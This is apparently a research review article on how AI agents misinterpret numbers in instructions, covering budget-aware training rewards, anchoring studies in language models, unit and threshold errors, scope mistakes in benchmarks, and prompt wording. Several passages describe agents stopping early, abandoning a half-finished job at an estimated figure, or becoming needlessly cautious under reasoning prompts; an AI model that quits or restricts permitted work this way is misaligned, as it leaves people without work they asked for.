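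Before this training, seeing the numbers helped the models little. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model solved 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. With token budgets, the larger model stayed within the limit in fewer than half of its runs. These models may have understood the budget but lacked the skill to work within it. Ordinary training on task success produced an agent that solved more tasks but used about the same resources whatever its budget, as though the number were background information.

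The researchers then compared ten ways of making the budget count. In the simplest ones, the reward depends on whether the agent solved the task and whether it overspent:

| Reward | Solved within budget | Failed within budget | Solved over budget | Failed over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0 | Falls from 1 as overspending grows | Falls from 0 as overspending grows |

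Each row treats the budget differently. Gate-Neg makes it a hard constraint, since a failure within budget earns more reward than a success over budget. Sigmoid-Gate makes it a soft constraint. A fourth method, Dual, applies two penalties, one for how often the agent overspends at a given budget and one for how much it overspends on the current run.

The better methods taught the agents to adapt to their budgets. With a budget of 10 steps, the larger model made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when it had 32 steps. The agent trained only on task success made about one call per step in either case. The improvement carried over to budgets the agents hadn't trained on and, for step budgets, to a different set of tasks. No method produced an agent that always stayed within its limit.

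Agents trained with Gate-Neg, which treats the budget as a hard constraint, generally overspent least often, but they solved fewer tasks within budget. On average they fell 6.0 percentage points short of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 for Gate and 2.9 for Dual. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the severe penalty may make an agent hesitant as it nears the limit. If so, training can cause something like Sonnet 4.5's early finishing even when the countdown is accurate.

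Stopping every training episode at the budget scored an average of 7.6 points lower than Gate. Gate let agents exceed the budget but gave them no reward when they did, so they could learn from overspending. An enforced limit can therefore be the right choice for a deployed agent but a poor way to train one to stay within budget.

The trained agents in these experiments generally used more tokens and steps when they had a larger allowance, as they would if they treated a budget as a quota to use up. But the increase was clearest on hard tasks, and higher usage generally went with more solved tasks, so the agents seem to have used much of the extra allowance productively. With budgets for app calls, usage depended mainly on the difficulty of the task and changed little with the allowance.

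All the budgets in this training were ceilings, not estimates of the size of the job. The budget-based rewards were all designed to discourage or prevent overspending, even when the extra work would have finished the task. Such training might therefore make hardening more likely. For example, an agent might abandon a half-finished migration at 50,000 tokens because the engineer once estimated that it would take about that many. Lamb and colleagues didn't test for this. A fair test would include jobs that come with an estimate instead of a limit, and reward the agent for finishing them.

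## Numbers that were not instructions but shift the answer

A budget is meant to change an agent's work, but other numbers can change it by accident. For example, a mention of room 40 can raise the agent's estimate of how long a server clean-up will take. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. Participants saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) reports that the median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

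Researchers often express the strength of the effect as an anchoring index, which divides the shift in the answer by the shift in the anchor:

anchoring index = (answer after high anchor − answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the United Nations question, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index is 0 if the anchor made no difference and 1 if the answer moved as far as the anchor did. If the agent estimates 14 hours when the server is in room 10 and 22 hours when it is in room 90, the index is 8/80, or 0.1. Even with an index this low, the second estimate is more than 50% higher than the first.

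Human studies usually find an anchoring index of about 0.4 to 0.6, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025). The evidence in people is weaker for numbers they happen to see but don't have to compare with anything, such as a room number. *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a 2008 study that found such an effect and a much larger replication that didn't.

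### Telling a pull from a rule

An agent that treats an estimate as a hard rule has misread what the number is for. Anchoring can shift an agent's answer even when the agent correctly identifies 40 as a room number. Explaining what a number is for should therefore help with the first error but may do little about anchoring.

It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it took an estimate as a limit or was only influenced by it. Suppose the engineer says that the migration should take about 20 tool calls, and the agent stops after 22. It may have read 20 as a limit with a small margin, or it may have judged for itself how much checking the job needed and settled on less because it had seen the number 20.

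One way to test whether a number shifts an agent's answer is to repeat the same job with different figures in the instruction. The table shows how many calls four agents would make on a job that needs 30. The anchored agent has an index of 0.2.

| Figure in the instruction | Ignores it | Treats it as a ceiling | Copies it as a target | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 28 |
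| 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 32 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 36 |

The test needs several figures above and below what the job requires. With only 10 and 60, the agent that treats the figure as a ceiling makes 10 calls at the first and 30 at the second, which gives an index of 0.4 and looks like ordinary human anchoring. The tester also has to look at individual runs, because an agent that copies the figure in one run out of five and ignores it in the rest has exactly the same averages as the anchored agent.

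Moving part of the way toward a suggested number can be reasonable. The engineer's guess contains some information, so a colleague who expected 40 calls might sensibly lower her forecast to 30 on hearing "about 20". To show that the agent is biased, the tester should repeat the experiment with a number unrelated to the job, such as the room number. It also helps to ask whether the agent may make a twenty-first call. An anchored agent should answer yes, because it hasn't taken 20 as a limit.

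None of the anchoring studies described here ran this test on an agent's tool calls. The closest is *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026), which told six models that a passage had "exactly" a certain number of language errors and asked them to find the errors. The stated number was two too low or two too high. Going from the low number to the high one, a difference of four, raised the counts of the GPT and Claude models by 3.28 to 3.74, an index of 0.82 to 0.94. The counts of the two Gemini models changed by only 0.14 and 0.21, though these models found too few errors regardless of the prompt.

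The individual answers suggest that the models copied the high number rather than just moving close to it, though either could produce an average of 0.9. The GPT and Claude models repeated the number exactly in 93 to 100% of their outputs. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it reported the same error and five false ones.

Yang doesn't claim to separate anchoring from imitation or from following instructions. The word "exactly" also presents the number as a known fact, which a trusting reader would rely on. So the experiment is good evidence that a wrong figure can cause a miscount, but much weaker evidence that a vague estimate can.

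### How strongly models react

Huang and colleagues built a set of 100 questions to measure anchoring in language models. People wrote a few examples and DeepSeek-R1 generated more. People then chose questions that models were unlikely to have memorised, and looked up the answers. Sixty questions follow Tversky and Kahneman's two steps, with anchors between half and twice the true value. For example, avocado farms worldwide use 6.9 billion cubic metres of water each year, and the anchors for that question were 3.65 and 10.85. Each of the other 40 questions follows an unrelated statement. In one, the model reads that a drawer contains 939 socks and is then asked how many billion trees are in the Amazon rainforest.

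The researchers usually asked each question 100 times per condition. They counted a two-step question as anchored if the answers differed by more than chance would explain and the index was above 0.4. For the unrelated numbers, they required a difference larger than chance would explain and an average change of over 20%. By these rules, the 11 models were anchored on 22% to 61% of the questions. The table gives results for six of them.

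| Model | Two-step questions | Unrelated numbers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The column for unrelated numbers probably overstates the effect in the smallest models. The 20% rule counts a shift away from the anchor as much as a shift towards it. It also compares separate answers to the same question, which can differ by 20% simply because a model is erratic.

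Larger and newer models are generally less affected by anchors on questions with known answers. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* compared models in a pricing scenario and found an index of 0.13 for GPT-4o, 0.06 for GPT-4.5 and no effect in the others. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 50 factual questions with anchors 1.5 times too high or too low, and told the models that the anchors came from an unrelated random-number generator. GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small indices. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but 0.95 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, whose answers moved almost all the way to the anchors.

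These low scores may show only that the models knew the answers. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120B on known facts and invented quantities. The index was exactly zero for the facts and close to 1 for the invented quantities. Bose notes that relying on the anchor may be rational for the invented quantities, because it was the only information the model had.

The result with invented quantities is probably more relevant to agents, because no model's training data includes how long it takes to clean up this engineer's server. Even if a nearby number doesn't change a model's estimate of a mountain's height, it might strongly affect the model's estimate of the hours a private project will take, although none of these studies tested that.

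### Where the effect arises inside a model

Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability that a model gives to every answer from 0% to 100%, and used the average of that distribution rather than the model's written answer. The experiment tested six open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, on five questions modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's, with topics such as Asian countries and members of the European Union. Replacing an anchor of 10 with one of 65 raised the answer by a median of 7.17 percentage points, an index of 0.13. Depending on the question, the answer rose by 14 to 34 points for Gemma-2B and by 2 to 12 for Phi-2. In one case, the higher anchor lowered Llama-2-7B's answer by 6 points.

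The study also measured how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability. It split the prompt into four fields: the scene with the wheel, the comparison, the final question and the anchor. With three other fields, there are eight combinations S of fields to which one can add the anchor. The anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure from the theory of voting, is the average effect of adding it:

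β = ⅛ · Σ [log P(answer | S and anchor) − log P(answer | S)]

For Gemma-2B, the high anchor nearly always contributed more than the low one, in one case by a factor of 11.5. For GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor raised the answers but usually contributed less than the low one. Valencia-Clavijo concludes that the two measures capture different aspects of a model's sensitivity. A simpler explanation may be that the study averages β over all 101 possible answers. A higher average means that percentages in general became more likely, but it does not measure whether high percentages became more likely relative to low ones.

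Two other studies looked at the computation inside the model. Huang and colleagues added noise to selected words in ten questions, then restored the original values one layer at a time to see where this brought back Llama-3.1-8B's original output. Restoring the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" made a difference only before the middle of the model's 32 layers. Huang and colleagues therefore call the anchoring effect shallow and suggest that later reasoning can dilute it.

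That may be a feature of Llama. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B, each before and after training to follow instructions. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple choice, with nine answers spanning the range between a low and a high anchor. Before each question, they put a sentence about a slot machine that showed one of the anchors, or a row of Xs as a control. Adding the shifts towards the two anchors gives a rough index of 0.08 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen before instruction training, and 0.09 and 0.34 after it.

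They then searched each model for the parts that carry the effect. The pathways were mostly in the early layers of Llama but in the middle and late layers of Qwen. Connections between components explained the effect much better than single components did. Each method was scored from 0 to 1 on how early a small part of the network recovers the unanchored preference. The best method for connections scored above 0.91 in every model, while no method for components scored above 0.72. Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their most important connections, so a fix for one might work for the other. But instruction training changed which connections mattered most, so developers would have to recheck such a fix after further training.

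### Attempts to remove the effect

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models. The table gives the share of all questions on which each model was still anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask it to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Supply a background fact | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Ask it to improve its first answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
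| Train it on unanchored answers | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Contrast early and final layers (better of two versions) | 37.5% | 38.0% |
| Ask for independent criteria first | 24.7% | 40.8% |

No remedy removed the effect, and several made it worse. The background facts may have backfired because they could contain numbers of their own. For a question about plastic waste in the UK, the facts included the number of households, 27.8 million, which could have acted as a second anchor.

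The last remedy helped Llama most. The prompt had the model consider how it would judge the question without a reference value, reason briefly, and then answer. With Qwen, this reduced anchoring from 43.3% to 34.5% on the two-step questions but raised it from 35% to 50% on the unrelated numbers.

Huang and colleagues see reasoning as the most promising remedy, partly because the two reasoning models in their test had the lowest rates, but those models are also far larger than most of the others. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by testing Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each with reasoning on and off. Across the study's seven models, an anchor moved answers by an average of 0.163 of the response scale, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce this shift. The study had only five anchoring scenarios, and Claude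 rarely reasoned for more than a few hundred tokens, so longer reasoning might still help.

Kraishan also asked the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, and that could be chance.

Another idea is to request several estimates and average them. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. A remedy that works on one model may therefore not work on another.

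### Anchors in an agent's context

An agent's context contains many numbers that nobody meant as guidance. The description of a search tool may show a request for 10 results as an example, and an agent checking the migrated records might then fetch only 10 of them when 200 would be a sensible sample. A worked example in the system prompt may end with "estimated time: 3 hours" and lower the agent's estimate for a much larger job. Both cases are inferences from the question-and-answer experiments. The agent that fetches 10 records may instead be simply copying the example. A tester can check this by changing the example to 25 and seeing whether the agent fetches exactly 25.

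Jhang tested the effect of defaults directly by describing everyday decisions to models, telling them that one option had been preselected at random, and asking how likely that option was to be the better choice. The preselection had no confirmed effect, while advice from an independent adviser had a large one. The models apparently discounted a default that they had been told was arbitrary. This result may not extend to defaults such as a timeout preset to 30 seconds, because real software seldom labels its defaults as arbitrary and Jhang tested choices between two options.

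The best evidence concerns earlier judgements left in the conversation. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models that grade other models' work. Seven of them gave lower scores when the prompt included information about an earlier score, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted most, by 0.71. Presenting the task as a revision also affected the scores, and the comparison doesn't isolate how much of the shift came from the number.

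Models don't necessarily stick to their own earlier answers. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), models saw their own earlier answers over five turns. Stated confidence fell by about 3 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and barely changed in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This result is about confidence, though, and an agent could become less sure of an estimate without changing it.

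Suppose the agent tells the engineer at the start that the clean-up will take 3 hours, then discovers that half the records are damaged. The first estimate stays in its context and may lower the next one, in addition to the general tendency to underestimate remaining work, which Lin and colleagues measured. The engineer can check by giving the same findings to a fresh agent that hasn't seen the first estimate. If the fresh agent consistently says 9 hours and the original agent says 5, the first estimate is probably still lowering the original agent's answer.

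## Errors of unit, bound, threshold and scope

Suppose the engineer tells the agent to pause the migration "if more than 2% of records fail". The agent moves 10,000 records in batches of 1,000, and 30 records in the first batch fail. That is 3% of the batch but 0.3% of the database. An agent that applies the rule to each batch would pause, while one that applies it to the whole database would continue. Both treat 2% as a limit and calculate correctly, but one divides by a total the engineer didn't have in mind.

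Better arithmetic doesn't prevent this kind of error, because the agent calculates correctly with the wrong quantity. Basic numeracy has improved quickly. *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) screened eight models at the end of 2024 and excluded three for scoring below 80% on basic arithmetic. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) found that five open systems solved between 96.9% and 99.6% of simple word problems, but one of them still failed often when the same problems used different units.

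### Units and scale

Most unit errors leave the digits alone and change what they count.

| Text | Meaning | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| "Time out after 5 seconds", for a setting in milliseconds | 5,000 | Enters 5, which is 1,000 times too short |
| "Revenue: 4,250", under the heading "in thousands of dollars" | $4.25 million | Reports $4,250 |
| "The error rate rose by 2 percentage points", from 4% | 6% | Adds 2% of 4% and gets 4.08% |
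| "Fee: 1.500 euros", in a German contract | €1,500 | Pays €1.50 |

Atta-Duncan measured such errors by writing problems with exact answers and then restating the quantities in smaller units. One version might give a length in metres and the other in centimetres, but both ask for the answer in metres. Four of the five systems solved 97.1% to 99.9% of the restated problems. Mistral Small 4 solved only 69.9%, compared with 98.0% of the same problems in their original form. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000.

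In one of these problems, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the question is their total length in metres. Mistral correctly calculated the total as 3,630 centimetres but gave the answer as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. Boards 330 metres long don't exist, so general knowledge could have exposed the mistake. It would help much less with an unfamiliar company's revenue, where $4,250 and $4.25 million can both look plausible.

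Mistral's typical answer to the restated problems was 11 tokens long, while the Qwen models' answers were about 170 to 200. Mistral seems to have answered most of the problems without writing out a conversion, which may partly explain its errors. The experiment also shows that a test can make a model look worse than it is. On problems in scientific notation, Mistral first scored 0.5% because the grading program couldn't read answers such as 1.494 × 10⁴. After Atta-Duncan corrected for this, it scored 99.6%.

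Real documents are harder, because the unit is often far from the number. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) asked ten small open models 1,000 questions about the financial reports of 45 large US companies. Each model had to give a value, its scale (such as millions) and the page, and quote a passage containing the number. Software then checked that the quotation was genuine and contained the stated digits. For answerable questions, 944 wrong answers passed every check, and 57% of these had the wrong scale or unit. These scale and unit errors made up about 6% of all answers to answerable questions.

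The checks couldn't catch these errors because the quotation was genuine and the digits were correct. In a few cases the model had little chance of answering correctly, because the page with the answer didn't state the unit. Without those questions, the 57% falls only to 54%. The shares are somewhat uncertain because Nandula sorted the errors with fixed rules in the grading code and never did the planned manual review.

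All five ranked models with a reasoning mode made fewer of these undetected errors when they used it. For gpt-oss-20b, wrong answers that passed fell from 112 to 56. Sending rejected answers back for a second attempt increased the number for most of the models, because they sometimes found a genuine line containing their wrong figure. It couldn't reduce the number, because a wrong answer that had passed was never sent back.

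Stronger models seem to make fewer unit errors. In *FinChain* (2025), a test of financial reasoning, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek v3.2 each made unit or precision errors on 3 of 200 questions, compared with 12 for Mathstral. The lower counts include some rounding errors, such as when GPT-5-mini cut 175.5 credits to 175 before calculating a rebate.

Once a unit error gets into a model's reasoning, it can be hard to stop. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted mistakes in chains of reasoning and had models continue from there. The models often checked their work after an arithmetic mistake but frequently passed over a unit mistake without comment. GPT-4o-mini accepted one planted conversion and built its final answer on it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected. The unit results need some caution because many questions didn't specify a unit for the answer.

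All these tests concern written answers, so they are weak evidence about how often an agent enters a value in seconds in a field measured in milliseconds. An agent might also notice this mistake more easily. If it sets a timeout of 5 milliseconds, nearly every request fails immediately and it can look for the cause. The opposite mistake, a timeout of 5,000 seconds, causes no trouble until a request hangs, and then the agent waits for well over an hour.

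### The edge of a bound

"Up to 10 retries" allows ten and doesn't require any. "More than 3 failures" starts at four. "Between 5 and 10 backups" leaves open whether five and ten count, and an agent may settle the question by accident when it writes code. In Python, range(5, 10) runs from 5 to 9, so an agent that checks the rule with this code treats ten backups as one too many and may delete one. Agents can also get the type of bound wrong, as when a model writing a mathematical program weakens "exactly" to "at most".

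Comparisons near a bound are harder when the two quantities have different units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models which of two lengths or weights was larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. They measured how close the two quantities were by a margin:

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

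Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units, and the logarithms are to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1, or about −0.04. The minus sign means the second length is larger, and the small magnitude means the two are close. The models were accurate when the margin was large, but their accuracy dropped sharply as it approached zero.

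The researchers think these errors occur because the models don't convert both quantities to the same unit. The models seem to combine two rough cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. For 5 m and 3 cm, both cues favour the first length. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, they conflict, because 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit.

To test this, Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other. For one small Qwen model comparing metric lengths, the direction of the two cues explained 82% of the variation in its preferences, and the true margin explained 69%. Among close pairs, the figures were 76% and 2%, but the margin hardly varies among these pairs, so it can't explain much. Their experiments changing the model's internal state provide better evidence. Changing the parts that matched the two cues shifted its answers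 more effectively than changing the parts that matched other explanations.

An agent could meet the same conflict in a server log. Suppose it must raise an alert when a query takes more than 1.2 seconds, and the log shows 1,100 milliseconds. The margin is again about −0.04, and an agent that gives too much weight to the larger number raises a false alarm. This example is an inference, because the study didn't test times and its prompts asked directly for the larger quantity. If the agent first writes 1,100 milliseconds as 1.1 seconds, it can compare the two times in the same unit.

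### Conditions that trigger an action

When an action depends on a threshold, a small numerical difference can change the action. Goldsmith (2026), in *Let's Call It ~0-SUM Engineering*, a newsletter for programmers, describes a 454 kg pallet and a freight company that charges a higher rate for loads of 1,000 pounds or more. The model he tested used 2.20462 pounds per kilogram, got 1,000.9 pounds and correctly chose the higher rate. The common rounding of 2.2 would have given 998.8 pounds and the wrong rate. The model didn't make this mistake, so the case shows only how it could happen.

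A unit error can move a threshold. If an engineer wants a migration rolled back when the error rate rises "by more than 2 percentage points" from 4%, the threshold is 6%. An agent that reads this as a 2 percent increase will roll back a healthy migration when the rate reaches 4.1%.

An agent also has to notice that a condition has been met. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AGENTIF* with instructions from real agents. They collected the system prompts of 50 agents, 40 from GitHub and 10 from industry. GPT-4o drafted about 20 user requests for each agent, and human annotators rewrote them. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and contain 8,415 constraints in total. Some constraints always apply, some apply only under a condition, and others are implied by an example. One conditional constraint requires the keyword "paper" if the output exceeds 100 words.

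The models had much more trouble with conditional constraints than with constraints that always apply. GPT-4o followed 58.0% of the unconditional constraints but only 35.1% of the conditional ones whose condition had been met. DeepSeek-V3 did best on the latter, following 41.5%. No model followed every constraint in more than 27.2% of the instructions.

A model can fail a conditional constraint because it misjudges the condition or because it can't carry out the action. To separate these causes, Qi and colleagues removed the condition from the constraints that four models had failed. In the example, the instruction would become to include the keyword "paper". If the model then complied, they attributed the original failure to misjudging the condition. This caused more than 30% of the failures. For GPT-4o, that would mean missing roughly one met condition in five.

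This estimate may be somewhat high, since removing the condition also makes the sentence shorter and easier to follow. But it also leaves out a class of errors, because the researchers didn't grade constraints whose condition hadn't been met. An agent that rolled back a migration at 4.1% would not have counted as failing. The four models were GPT-4o, o1-mini, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and newer ones may do better.

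The study also doesn't show how well models handle numerical conditions in particular. Qi and colleagues sorted constraints by whether they concern format, content or tools, so a condition that can be checked by counting, such as "if the output exceeds 100 words", falls into the same group as one that requires judgment, such as "if the response contains sensitive content".

Numerical conditions may also become true partway through a job. If the rule is to stop after more than 50 failed records, an agent that checks once and finds 48 has to check again. AGENTIF graded responses to instructions rather than long runs, so it offers little evidence about whether an agent would remember to do so.

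### What the number covers

The agent with 30 failed records had to decide whether "2% of records" meant 2% of each batch or 2% of the whole database. Agents face similar choices about which period a figure covers and whether it applies to a part or the total.

*FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested agents on 500 questions that each asked for one figure from a financial database. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, answered 90.8% correctly. Of its 46 failures, 29 involved the wrong period. The paper does not name unit errors as a cause, though the seven failures it groups under "other" could include some.

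An agent was asked for a company's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in March 2023. It requested the figure for "2023FY", but the database names fiscal years after the year in which they start, so the right label was "2022FY" and the agent retrieved a real figure for the wrong year. Kim and Huang point out that the agent had understood the question, and they blame the database tool, whose description didn't explain the labels. The problem barely arises for companies whose fiscal year ends in December, for which the agent answered about 96% of questions correctly. For non-US companies with a March year-end, it answered 64.7% correctly, though there were only 17 questions.

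Nine of the other failures involved the wrong item, such as gross production instead of net production, or one component when the question asked for the total. Similarly, 30% of the undetected errors in Nandula's experiment were values taken from the right line of a table but the wrong period or column. According to *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), even the stronger models, which usually apply the physics correctly, sometimes calculate a different quantity from the one requested.

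The agent may also use the right kind of figure but leave out some of the items. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested this with 70 requests about complete spreadsheets and data files. Professionals in 13 fields wrote the requests, based on work where AI models had failed them, and 791 criteria for the answers, about 11 per request. For 39 of the requests, the criteria require every item that belongs in the answer and forbid any other. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

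The researchers ran 20 model configurations, with five attempts at each task and up to an hour per attempt. Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%, and the median configuration passed 19.3%.

One task was to list the leases in a property manager's workbook "with discounts ending or actionable breaks". A break is an opportunity to end the lease early. Muse Spark 1.3 correctly listed six leases whose discounts were ending, but missed three that qualified only because of a break. The workbook lists the breaks on a separate tab, and a filter hides one of the three. If the manager had used this answer to add up the rent at stake, the total would have been too low because it left out those three leases.

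GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake with a list of medical data codes. It found only three of the eight codes for housebound patients, but gave the right value for each. An incomplete answer like this doesn't look wrong, because every item in it is correct. The same is true when an agent reports the first page of a tool's results as the total.

The low pass rates don't mean models get the scope wrong in most tasks, because the benchmark also tests many other skills, such as linking tabs and reading colour codes, and the grading is strict. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria, independently of the others, would pass only about 40% of the time. The professionals also chose tasks they knew were difficult for AI.

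The models may not have misread these requests. Muse Spark may have overlooked the words "or actionable breaks", or it may have interpreted them correctly but never opened the right tab. Garre and colleagues classify the error as incomplete retrieval, which fits either explanation. A tester could find out more by asking the model, before it opens the file, which leases the request covers. If it names both conditions and still returns six leases, the problem is probably in the search.

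## Wording prompts so that numbers keep their meaning

The simplest remedy for a misread number is to say what the number is for. Instead of "The migration should take about 20 tool calls", the engineer could write, "I estimate about 20 tool calls, but that isn't a limit." This should prevent hardening, where the agent treats an estimate as a rule, because the agent no longer has to guess whether "should" is a forecast or a wish. Similarly, if $500 is a limit, calling it one guards against softening, where the agent treats a limit as an estimate.

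No published experiment appears to have given agents the same number with and without a label. The evidence for this technique and most of the others is indirect or is only advice from the companies that make the models.

Advice from OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that exact wording matters. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* describes the model as interpreting prompts in "a literal and thorough manner". Anthropic's general guide to models up to Claude Fable 5.2 warns that a user who asks Claude to "suggest some changes" may get suggestions when they wanted the changes made. According to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5*, Claude will follow an overly specific instruction even when a change of plan would be better, and will fill the gaps in a vague one with its own assumptions. "About 20 tool calls" risks both problems because the figure is specific but its purpose is vague.

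Numbers outside the user's message matter too. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, which holds developers' standing instructions for coding agents. An old line there, such as "keep jobs under 20 calls", would contradict the engineer's label. OpenAI warns that conflicting guidance can make the model stop early, and recommends auditing these files and telling the model that the user's instructions come first.

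### Stating a constraint or asking the model to find it

A popular trick question asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, which is 50 metres away in one version. Most frontier models answer "walk", although the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested 14 models on 100 scenarios of this kind, each with a tempting cue and an unstated constraint. They wrote four versions of each scenario:

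- Active: the hidden constraint applies.
- Removed: the cue is still there, but the constraint no longer applies. In the car-wash case, the person might only want to buy a voucher.
- Explicit: the active version plus one sentence that states the constraint.
- Filler: the active version plus a neutral sentence of similar length.

Averaged over the models, accuracy was 83% on the active version, 93% on the explicit one and 76% on the one with filler. Stating the constraint helped, and the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. Labels may also help, because they too state something the model would otherwise have to infer.

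Li and colleagues then tested four prompts on ten of the models. Each prompt tells the model to think harder without stating the constraint. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Prompt | Constraint applies | Constraint doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | +1.2 | −47.5 |
| List the preconditions first | +4.3 | −42.3 |
| Break the goal into parts | +3.4 | −45.8 |
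| Imagine that the tempting option is unavailable | +2.0 | −43.6 |

With the prompt to list preconditions, accuracy rose from about 84% to 88% where the constraint applied and fell from about 71% to 29% where it didn't. All four prompts led the models to mention the prerequisite in most answers, whether or not it mattered, and the models then tended to choose the cautious option.

The 29% is low enough to raise doubts about the test, since guessing would score around 50% if each question has two main answers. Four strong models also scored 22% or less on the removed versions with just their reasoning mode switched on. Reasoning may make these models far too cautious, or some of the removed versions may still give a careful reader a reason to choose the cautious answer. One model, Qwen3-32B, graded every response, so a quirk in its grading could also have contributed to the low scores.

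Li and colleagues define their scenarios by a salient cue, which need not be a number. In the car wash scenario the cue is a short distance, but that is a plain fact that nobody would take for a limit or an estimate. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about quantity misreading, but it gives a good reason to be careful with prompts such as "Before you start, list every constraint." An agent may well include the 20 tool calls in that list.

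In the study's experiments on two open models, a simple classifier predicted from the models' internal states whether the constraint applied, with an accuracy of 94.5% for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied the internal state from the explicit version into the active one. This moved Qwen strongly towards the right answer but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS. The classifier's accuracy may partly reflect differences in wording between the versions. Still, the result fits Kruthof's finding with research briefs, where models could repeat a constraint almost perfectly and then break it.

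A safer way to have the model restate quantities is to ask for each number's status as well:

> Before you start, list each number in my message and say whether it is a limit, a preference, an estimate or a fact. The result does not have to match an estimate.

This targets hardening and softening, and it lets the user correct a misreading before it does harm, provided someone reads the list. The closest test is of Goel and colleagues' form for hard and soft requirements, which had no place for estimates. The model still hardened some preferences when it used the form. Restating a brief at checkpoints helped only some of the models Kruthof tested.

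When software summarizes the earlier part of a long job, the summary can also lose whether a number was an estimate or a rule. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5.1 includes a sample instruction for such summaries, to keep preferences and constraints "stated exactly" and numbers exact. It doesn't mention estimates, so a summary could turn "about 20" into "20". The word "estimates" could be added to the instruction.

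### Ranges

An engineer who writes "15 to 40 tool calls" instead of "20" shows roughly how unsure he is, which should stop an agent from reading the estimate too exactly. But the range doesn't show which value he thinks is most likely, and an agent that reads it strictly can mistake either end for a limit. An agent that treated 20 as a ceiling might now treat 40 as one, and might also make needless calls to reach 15.

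The limited evidence doesn't favour ranges. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) tested how well models judge numerical claims against written evidence. It included true claims reworded so that they stayed true, for example by changing "25 percent" to "between 20 and 30 percent" or "1,025 dollars" to "about 1000 dollars". GPT-4o accepted 80% of the original claims, 69% of those with "about" and 55% of those with a range. For GPT-5, the figures were 76%, 75% and 73%. The comparison is rough because some claims couldn't be reworded, and judging a fact is different from following an instruction. A range is probably most useful with a label, as in "I estimate 15 to 40 calls."

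### Reasons

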